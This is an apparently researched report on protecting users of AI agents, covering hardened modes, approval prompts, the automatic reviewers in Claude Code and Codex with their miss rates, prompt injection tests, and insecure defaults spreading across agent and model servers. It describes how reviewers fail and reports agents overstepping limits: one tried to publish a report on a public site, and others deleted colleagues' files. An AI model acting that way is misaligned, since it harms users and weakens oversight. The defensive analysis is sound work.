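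A better-timed prompt might lead more people to turn on extra protection. Facebook showed these messages at the top of the news feed, where nothing in particular was at stake. An agent could suggest Lockdown Mode when the user connects a mailbox or uploads a folder of confidential documents. When asked how they decided which accounts to protect, one campaign worker answered, "Mostly, what I'm prompted for". OpenAI already labels some settings "Elevated Risk", such as network access in Codex, and explains when they are appropriate. The label informs users who are about to take a risk, but it doesn't turn on any protection.

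In a managed workspace, an administrator can make the decision for staff by putting them in a Lockdown Mode role. Staff then can't regain a blocked feature until someone removes them from the role. The hospital administrator could assign the role to everyone who handles patient records and allow only the apps they need. Staff wouldn't have to recognise that they were at risk, and nobody would stand out among their colleagues if they all had the same restrictions.

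The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists did something similar for the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records. Mader and colleagues describe how it gave nearly 400 journalists human support and convenient tools with strong security settings, such as encryption for all communication. The investigation stayed secret even though many of them had little experience with secure technology.

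Developers can also require certain users to turn on extra protection. Meta now requires it for some higher-risk accounts. Since June 1, OpenAI has required Advanced Account Security for individuals who get its most capable cybersecurity models through a vetting programme. Organisations can instead confirm that their login system resists phishing.

This works best where an organisation has authority over the accounts. A freelance journalist has no administrator, and while campaigns have staff who could set rules, consultants and volunteers keep sensitive material in personal accounts that the campaign can't control. Some campaign staff also avoid anything that might lock the candidate out, since "none of them thinks they're going to be targeted".

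A user who finds a hardened mode too restrictive could also use it for only some tasks. OpenAI lets personal users turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat and keep it on for the rest of the account. The journalist could turn it off just for the chat where she plans a holiday. This is much better than Apple's approach to attachments, which requires users to turn off the whole mode to open one file. Mader doubted that people who had to do this regularly would keep turning it back on.

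But she still has to judge which chats are safe. Lockdown Mode also does not change ChatGPT's memory, so details from a protected conversation could be available in an unprotected one. It is safer to start with the mode on and make exceptions than to turn it on only for dangerous work, because the user may not recognise the danger in time. A fake tip with a hidden instruction looks like any other tip, and the journalist might open it in an ordinary chat to decide whether to pursue it.

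## Do approval prompts protect users, and does automatic review do better?

If the journalist opens the fake tip in an ordinary chat, a permission prompt may be her last chance to stop a hijacked agent. Prompts have an advantage over hardened modes because users don't have to know in advance that they are at risk. But the user has to read the prompt, understand it and be willing to refuse. Phone and browser makers had years of experience with this problem before agents existed.

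### Warnings on phones and in browsers

Android used to list an app's requested permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Similarly, of 24 people in the observed group, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it.

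Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about them correctly. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as chose the right answer.

About a fifth of the people in the observed group understood permissions reasonably well. Felt and colleagues thought this minority could protect everyone else by complaining in app reviews, which most people read. That wouldn't work for an agent's prompts, because each one concerns a single action on one person's machine and nobody else sees it.

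Browser warnings did better. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), used data from Firefox and Chrome to see what people did after more than 25 million real warnings. The table shows how often they ignored the warning and went on to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
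| The browser can't confirm a secure connection to the real site (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two warnings were almost always correct. SSL warnings were often false alarms, because a badly configured website can trigger one without any attack. These false alarms may be one reason people ignored SSL warnings more often.

The gap between the browsers on SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the same warning at every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when the connection failed, so its figures left out warnings that users might have taken more seriously. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this omission could explain up to 15 of the gap's 37 percentage points.

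Technical skill didn't seem to make people more cautious. Users of Linux and of early test versions, who are probably more skilled than average, ignored several of the warnings more often than other users.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's later redesign of Chrome's SSL warning, which had a bright blue button for leaving the site and a plain link for continuing that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". The share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. But people understood the new text little better than the old, so the design had mostly steered them to the safe choice without explaining the danger.

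An agent's developer can't easily copy this. For an SSL warning, leaving the site is nearly always the safe choice, so the browser can push everyone towards it. Most of an agent's permission prompts concern harmless commands, so the right answer is usually yes. Pushing users to refuse would stop a lot of legitimate work, and they would probably learn to ignore the push.

### Why people stop reading

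Habituation, a weaker response to something a person has encountered repeatedly, sets in quickly with security warnings. A brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes on each day of a working week. Attention to the warnings fell over the week, recovering only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and obeyed warnings about privacy permissions less and less often.

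Vance and colleagues also tested warnings that changed their appearance, such as by turning red or jiggling. People kept obeying these at a much higher rate. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university, reports a 20% improvement in attention and adherence. However, a coding agent can show more prompts in a day than a phone user sees in months of installing apps, so the novelty might wear off sooner.

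People may also have good reasons to stop reading prompts. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are often making a rational economic choice, because the effort of following it is a far greater burden than the direct losses from attacks that it prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hobby programmer gets 100 prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all takes about 17 minutes a day, or 69 hours over 250 days. If this prevents one ruined weekend every five years, she spends almost 350 hours to avoid losing perhaps 16, so she would be better off clicking "approve" without reading.

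When other people bear the loss, clicking through approval prompts may be rational for the user but bad for everyone taken together. A hospital clerk who does this saves her own time, but patients suffer if the agent leaks their records.

### One dangerous command among many

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people review a coding agent's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

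The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A product that ran a command only if both the tester and the reviewer approved it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Keeping these testers as a second check would therefore have added very little protection, and they would still have faced all the interruptions.

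The testers also got worse with repetition. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. This fits research on habituation. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed.

The 13.6% figure comes from testers who had no code or passwords of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own computers. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. If the people who clicked fastest got through the most prompts, that could also explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%, because they would have given more of the later answers.

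We can infer little about a careful expert from the average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result would look the same if everyone caught about one in seven such commands or if one person in seven caught nearly all of them. Some mix of abilities is plausible, since a fifth of the participants in the Android study were competent.

The 89% figure alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is useful, because a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% on this test. Anthropic ran separate tests to measure how often its reviewer blocks harmless actions.

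People did much better in an experiment with shorter sessions and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the ones that went too far.

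The difference probably has several causes. Participants saw 18 prompts instead of 50 or more, and the prompts used plain language to describe actions such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The unrequested actions were also milder. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport, perhaps because they thought it was helpful, while only about a fifth approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

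In a second group of 44 people, a model reviewed each action first. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked those seven only 53.9% of the time. A reviewer that refers suspicious actions to the user still depends on the user's judgment.

### How users get rid of prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users click without thinking, but the rate alone is weak evidence of that because most of the commands are harmless. Codex's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate.

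The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts a task. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may just want the work done differently. But the rejection rate is a better clue, and it suggests that people do push back when they are asked rarely and about something they understand.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because people rarely report damage that was prevented.

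Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A user too busy to study every command might still stop at one marked as impossible to undo.

Users often respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval (a shell is a program that carries out typed commands). Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

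OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside its sandbox. One person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no protections.

Suppose a quarter of sessions have no checks and the agent attempts dangerous commands equally often in every session. Even if users caught every dangerous command in the other sessions, prompts would stop only 75% of the total, a smaller share than the reviewer blocked in Anthropic's test.

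However, a new default doesn't automatically reach people who already bypass the checks, because they can keep the mode they chose. Some of them may run the agent in an isolated environment, where bypassing the checks is much less dangerous. The benefit therefore depends partly on how many of the others would accept an automatic reviewer when they wouldn't accept prompts. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely.

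Anthropic also looked for harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how serious each harmful action was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

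This evidence is useful because it concerns people's own projects, but the users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better backups. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

### How an automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps an action goes through:

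1. Claude Code lets some actions through without review. It can read and search files, edit files in the project folder, and do anything that a narrow rule written by the user allows.
2. For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions are to block the action if in doubt.
3. If the quick filter objects, the model considers the action again and reasons through it before deciding.
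4. If the answer is still no, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The quick filter uses little compute and catches more of the dangerous actions, but it also flags many harmless ones. The slower review uses more compute and corrects most of those false alarms, and it is needed only for the small share of actions that the filter flags.

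Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to approve an action it would otherwise block. Anthropic also leaves out the web pages and files the agent reads, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like prompt injection.

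The reviewer starts with more than 20 rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off logging. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in. An organisation can mark its own servers and services as trusted too.

Anthropic's staff use auto mode too, and the company describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. No attacker was involved, and Claude was trying to finish the job. The reviewer stopped it and asked the user what to do.

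Codex's reviewer, called Auto-review, has a narrower role. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* explains that it answers only the requests that would otherwise interrupt the user, mostly requests to do something outside the sandbox. Users have to turn it on, and doing so doesn't loosen the sandbox's restrictions.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without needing approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

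| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need no review | Reading, searching, edits in the project folder, and actions that narrow rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer can see | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant results from its tools |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user, after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn, after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
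| If the user disagrees with a refusal | The user can switch modes or run the command personally | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

Auto-review doesn't check commands that run inside the sandbox, so the sandbox has to limit the damage from harmful ones. But a sandbox also interferes with work that needs the network or other folders, which is why OpenAI's users were writing such broad exceptions.

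OpenAI combines the reviewer with other controls for its own staff. OpenAI (2026) describes a company-wide configuration that keeps Codex in the sandbox, allows a list of expected websites and blocks others. Staff can't override these limits, and the company logs what the agent does.

### How often reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistakes:

miss rate = dangerous actions allowed / all dangerous actions

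false-block rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions

Making a reviewer stricter usually lowers the first rate and raises the second. Anthropic's results from March 2026 show the trade-off between its two looks:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both looks |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
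| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those 52 actions came from real sessions. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer could wrongly treat that request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

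Anthropic said in March that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August, it reported that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Both statements can be true because the August tests measured how people typically review, not how well a careful person can.

The reviewer had also improved by then. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. The reviewer then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.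 These rates can't be compared with the 17%, since the attacks were artificial and designed to find weaknesses.

OpenAI's results for Auto-review look similar. In April 2026, it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overreached and 99.3% of those involving the main kinds of prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data are included, although Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the attacks it missed weren't serious. OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and that the company's testers had misled it.

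One test compared the two products directly. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July:

| Agent | Successful attacks with a reviewer | Successful attacks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with three recent Claude models | None | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude Code result is weak evidence of how well its reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. In Codex, attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as in the mode with neither a reviewer nor a sandbox. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, without the protections in the two companies' browser products. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

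### What a reviewer doesn't know

Both reviewers did far worse in a test where the user's request left out important limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete the files from certain old experiments but didn't mention that it was allowed to delete only that user's files. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approved.

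Across the three products, reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system. They put the same recorded actions to the reviewers again, with and without the extra sentence:

| Product | Misses without stated limits | Misses with stated limits | False blocks without | False blocks with |
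|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of mistakes, which a stricter reviewer usually can't do. Using a more powerful model as the reviewer didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced misses in Claude Code only because the model refused to answer at the second review, which Claude Code treats as a block.

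Stating the limits improved the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted to exceed them in 384 runs, which left the reviewers much less to catch.

These miss rates don't describe everyday use. The benchmark deliberately leaves out the limits, and 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known it. The added sentences were also complete because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key, whereas a real user would probably forget something.

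In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) found that adding examples of what each rule in a written policy does and doesn't cover helped all 23 models catch more violations, and 21 also raised fewer false alarms. With the examples, the best-documented model caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, and the test cases were artificial, but the result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues.

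The best argument for keeping people involved is that the user usually knows whose files the agent may delete, even if the request doesn't mention it. The user could apply that knowledge if the prompt read "delete 14 files belonging to Maria", but not if it showed only a command with a list of file numbers. A developer could also ask users about the limits once, before the agent starts, when they seem to pay more attention than they do to the fiftieth command.

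### Who gains and who loses

The hobby programmer probably gains the most from automatic review. She gets many prompts about commands that rarely matter, and like many users she would soon approve them without reading or allow all Python commands. A reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions is much better than either. People who install her library benefit too, because the reviewer also checks commands that could affect them but that she has little reason to read closely. She would be worse off only if having the reviewer led her to turn off a sandbox she already had.

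At the hospital, whether automatic review does better than approval prompts depends on the job. Most of the staff can't judge a shell command, so asking them to approve one protects nobody, and automatic review would be better. But the reviewer has no information about which records a clerk may open or which bank account belongs to a supplier unless the administrator writes it down.

The hospital should therefore keep prompts for a few actions with serious consequences, such as paying a new supplier. If a clerk sees three such prompts a day, each with the recipient and the amount in plain words, she has a fair chance of noticing a wrong one. The person most likely to lose from a full switch to automatic review is an engineer who maintains the hospital's servers and actually reads every command. He knows things about the system that the reviewer doesn't, and a single mistake could interrupt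 care.

Automatic review could make the journalist safer or less safe, depending on the task. If she leaves an agent to go through 40,000 leaked pages overnight, nobody is awake to answer prompts. Her realistic choice is between a reviewer and no checks, and the reviewer is clearly better. When she works with a source's messages, the agent may take only a dozen actions, so she can read every prompt, and she knows that a certain name must never leave the laptop. Replacing her judgment with a reviewer's would then make her less safe, provided the prompts are clear enough to understand.

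She also faces attackers who can keep trying. Suppose that ten separate attacks each get her agent to attempt something harmful, and that the reviewer misses 7% of such attempts, as it did with Apollo's attacks. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Most attacks would fail before that point, because current models resist most injected instructions. But a miss rate acceptable to the hobby programmer is too high for someone whose source could go to prison after a single leak. For that work she needs an agent that cannot send the files out, whoever approves its actions.

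## How does a poor default spread from one deployment to many?

A default that stops an agent from sending files out protects the journalist only if her installation includes it. Instead of using the developer's installer, many people run a command from a tutorial, copy a colleague's configuration file or ask a model to set everything up. Any of these methods can set defaults that differ from the developer's.

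### Four routes

Ollama, a free program that runs language models on a person's own machine, illustrates several of the routes. It has no built-in login. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ordinary installer makes Ollama accept connections only from the machine it runs on. The official Docker image, a ready-made package with everything the program needs, accepts connections from other machines when users start it with the standard command. Tutorials also tell readers how to open Ollama to other computers. Unless a firewall blocks the connection, a stranger can then use or delete the owner's models.

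A setting can get from one installation to many in four ways:

1. Someone installs the product, finds that it works and never opens the settings.
2. Someone loosens a setting to solve a problem and publishes the configuration file. Other people copy the whole file, including a setting they didn't need.
3. A company builds the setting into a template or software kit. Other companies build products on it, and their customers may not know the setting exists.
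4. A language model writes the configuration or the code. It tends to repeat what is common in public examples, and its output may become another public example.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people install a model server. Of these, 70,000 use the ordinary installer, which keeps the server closed, and 2% of them later open it. The other 30,000 follow a copied recipe that opens the server, and 90% leave it open:

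70,000 × 0.02 + 30,000 × 0.90 = 1,400 + 27,000 = 28,400 open servers

The recipe accounts for 95% of the open servers, though fewer than a third of the users followed it. If the recipe had kept the server closed and 2% of its users had opened theirs, there would have been 2,000 open servers in total. A developer who checks only the official installer would miss the cause of nearly all the open servers.

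### Factory passwords and open databases

The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, spread in 2016 through devices still on their factory settings. It searched the internet for devices such as home routers and cameras, and tried to log in with 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory defaults. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its growth to a peak of 600,000 infections. The paper linked the passwords to 84 devices or vendors, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The attackers therefore relied largely on defaults chosen by a few dozen manufacturers.

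Much of the damage fell on people who didn't own the devices. The attackers used the devices to flood websites with traffic, and the hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than a terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The owner of a hijacked camera might notice nothing, and so had little reason to change the password.

MongoDB, a popular database program, had a similar problem. It left access control off by default, and its early versions also accepted connections from any network. In 2015, three students at Saarland University in Germany found nearly 40,000 MongoDB databases open on the internet. Around the end of 2016, attackers began wiping such databases and demanding a ransom. By the second week of January 2017, the security researchers Victor Gevers and Niall Merrigan had counted more than 27,000 affected servers.

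MongoDB's main installation packages had limited new databases to local connections since 2014. That default didn't protect people who still ran older versions, or who had opened a newer one so that a web server could reach it.

### Copied code

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) measured how insecure code spreads from a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They classified security-related snippets from the site as secure or insecure, then looked for copies in 1.3 million Android apps. They found copies in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps (about 196,000) had at least one insecure snippet.

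One common kind of insecure snippet turns off the check that an app is talking to the real server. This removes an error message during testing, so the answer appears to work and other programmers copy it. An app may contain a snippet that it never runs, so the figure doesn't show how many apps an attacker could have exploited.

AI companies have copied from each other too. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw in Meta's Llama Stack that let anyone who could reach a certain network connection run code on the server. The security company Oligo then found almost the same flaw in software from NVIDIA and Modular, and in two open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang. Programmers had copied some files nearly line for line, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Meta fixed its version in October 2024, but SGLang's fixes were still incomplete more than a year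 later.

Lumelsky adds that code-generating tools repeat common examples, safe or not, but the evidence for this route is weaker. The security company Trend Micro searched more than 19,000 code repositories for MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. It reports in *Hunt Them All* that 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories it classified by hand showed signs of AI-generated code, a share it considers disproportionate. That doesn't show that the models caused the flaws, because people who leave the coding to a model may also know less about security.

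### Copied skills

Skills are a newer kind of copied material. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *GitSkills* (2026) describes a collection in which 50.5% of the files were exact copies of another file. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that people share skills without version numbers or declared dependencies, so registries don't track the copies. If an author corrects a dangerous instruction, nobody knows who else has the uncorrected version.

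Salerno and colleagues cite *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) as showing that people often copy skills and leave their behavioural constraints largely unchanged, but the study's results are more complicated. Gao and colleagues matched 2,462 software-related skills in GitHub projects to originals in a public registry. Three-quarters were near-verbatim copies, and 53% never changed after someone added them to a project. Of the unchanged skills, 40% had an original that its author had since updated.

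Gao and colleagues examined 188 of the 621 copies that were altered on arrival. About 31% had changes to the rules and recommendations for the agent's behaviour, which is too many to call "largely unchanged". But fewer than 2% had changes to the instructions on dealing with the user, such as when to ask for confirmation, and about 6% had changes to those on handling failures. If the sample is typical, only about 8% of all the copied skills arrived with altered behavioural rules, mainly because most people altered nothing.

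Copying a skill is useful when the original is careful. Some skills include a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes a branch of code, and each copy keeps that rule. The hospital administrator could also copy an invoice-processing skill written for a test system, where its author saw no need for confirmation before a payment. A skill's instructions are only text, so the agent's permission settings may still stop the payment, but the skill would include no reminder to check it.

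### How many agents and servers are open?

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can connect to email and calendars, became popular in the last week of January 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of installations visible on the internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week.

SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure of OpenClaw systems on a default that accepts connections from any network, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). But Censys and a security advisory on GitLab describe OpenClaw as local-only by default. The accounts may refer to different installations, because the Docker version needs wider network access than the ordinary one.

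The counts also differ widely. Besides Censys, they come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, from Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, from *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, and from the website longform.social, which cites a later Censys scan:

| Date in 2026 | Exposed OpenClaw installations | Reported by |
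|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys |
| Early February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February 12 | More than 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| Late March | About 500,000 | *ASTELD* |
| March 31 | 63,070 | longform.social |

The last two figures are only days apart, but one is eight times the other. This gap probably comes from how the researchers counted, so the table doesn't reliably show how quickly exposure grew or shrank.

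An exposed installation is one that a stranger can reach, but not necessarily one that anyone has broken into. Most of the installations in the January scan still required a secret token. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes what can happen without such protection. A security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels, read the passwords and keys for connected apps, and sent the agent chat messages to take over the container it ran in.

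There is much less evidence of real attacks. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 OpenClaw installations in its data, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches. The link doesn't prove that attackers got in through OpenClaw, and other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. The share of installations with known weaknesses is also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%.

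Poor defaults can also spread through tool servers. The first version of MCP, published in November 2024, did not require authentication. Later versions describe how remote servers should authenticate users, but Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that the protocol still doesn't enforce it. On April 28, 2026, Censys observed 12,520 MCP services, and 42.6% of them offered exactly the same tools as at least one other service, which suggests that many came from a shared template or product.

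*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% offered tools without authentication. Most of the open servers it sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

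Other studies give more alarming percentages but measure different things. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to give an app access to an account. A server without OAuth may still require a key, as 29% of those in Zhou and colleagues' study did. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that all 119 servers in a sample listed their tools to anyone who asked. But Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that a well-built server can show this list and still refuse to run the tools for a stranger.

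The number of model servers a study finds depends on how long the study lasts. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 hosts running Ollama over 293 days, nearly half of them set up to call tools. Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 addresses over a year but only about 13,000 on an average day, and a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day. Even so, the daily number rose by 53% between February 2025 and February 2026.

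### When one attack works on everyone

The cameras shared default passwords, so a password that let Mirai's operators into one camera also let them into every other camera that still used it. This is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they have the same weakness. If each camera had come with its own password, Mirai's operators would have had to guess each one separately.

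Suppose each of 10,000 installations has a 1% chance of a break-in this year. If their weaknesses are unrelated, about 100 will have a break-in, and the total will rarely exceed 130. If they all share one setting, and there is a 1% chance that someone learns to exploit it, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

The second case is worse even though the averages match. Ten thousand hijacked machines can knock out a website that a hundred couldn't, and there aren't enough security specialists to help 10,000 victims at once. Attackers also have more reason to look for a weakness that many users share. If an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $100 per victim, it loses money against 100 victims but makes $950,000 against 10,000.

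Agents can fail in the same way even when their owners have never copied anything from each other. Many agents use the same model, automatic reviewer and default rules, so a hidden instruction that gets past the reviewer once may work on many of them. An attacker can put the instruction on a popular web page, where many agents may read it.

Giving everyone different settings would make mass attacks harder, but it would also make agents harder to maintain. When thousands of installations share a flaw, the developer can write one fix for all of them.

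### Why old installations stay as they were

The fix still has to reach people. Xu and colleagues studied Ollama servers running versions with one of five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses had an upgraded server by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. A server that was upgraded but moved to a new address would count as a disappearance, so the true upgrade rate may be higher.

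A fall in the share of outdated servers can overstate how many owners upgraded. Two months after Ollama fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the share of servers with an older version had fallen from 61% to 41%. Most of that fall came from old servers going offline and new ones coming online with newer software.

Depending on the flaw, between 882 and 1,796 addresses were already out of date when they first appeared, running a version older than the fix. The most common version over the year was released in 2024, just before a fix for a serious flaw. It may have persisted because old templates specify it, or because researchers run it on decoy servers to attract attackers.

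Developers also choose to apply stricter settings only to new users, because changing old installations can break something people rely on. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can at least notify existing users or switch them over, but the developer of a free program may not know who its users are. Cloud providers could help by warning customers whose servers are open. The ten largest in Xu and colleagues' study hosted 47% of the observed Ollama exposure, counted by address and day.

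### Good defaults spread too

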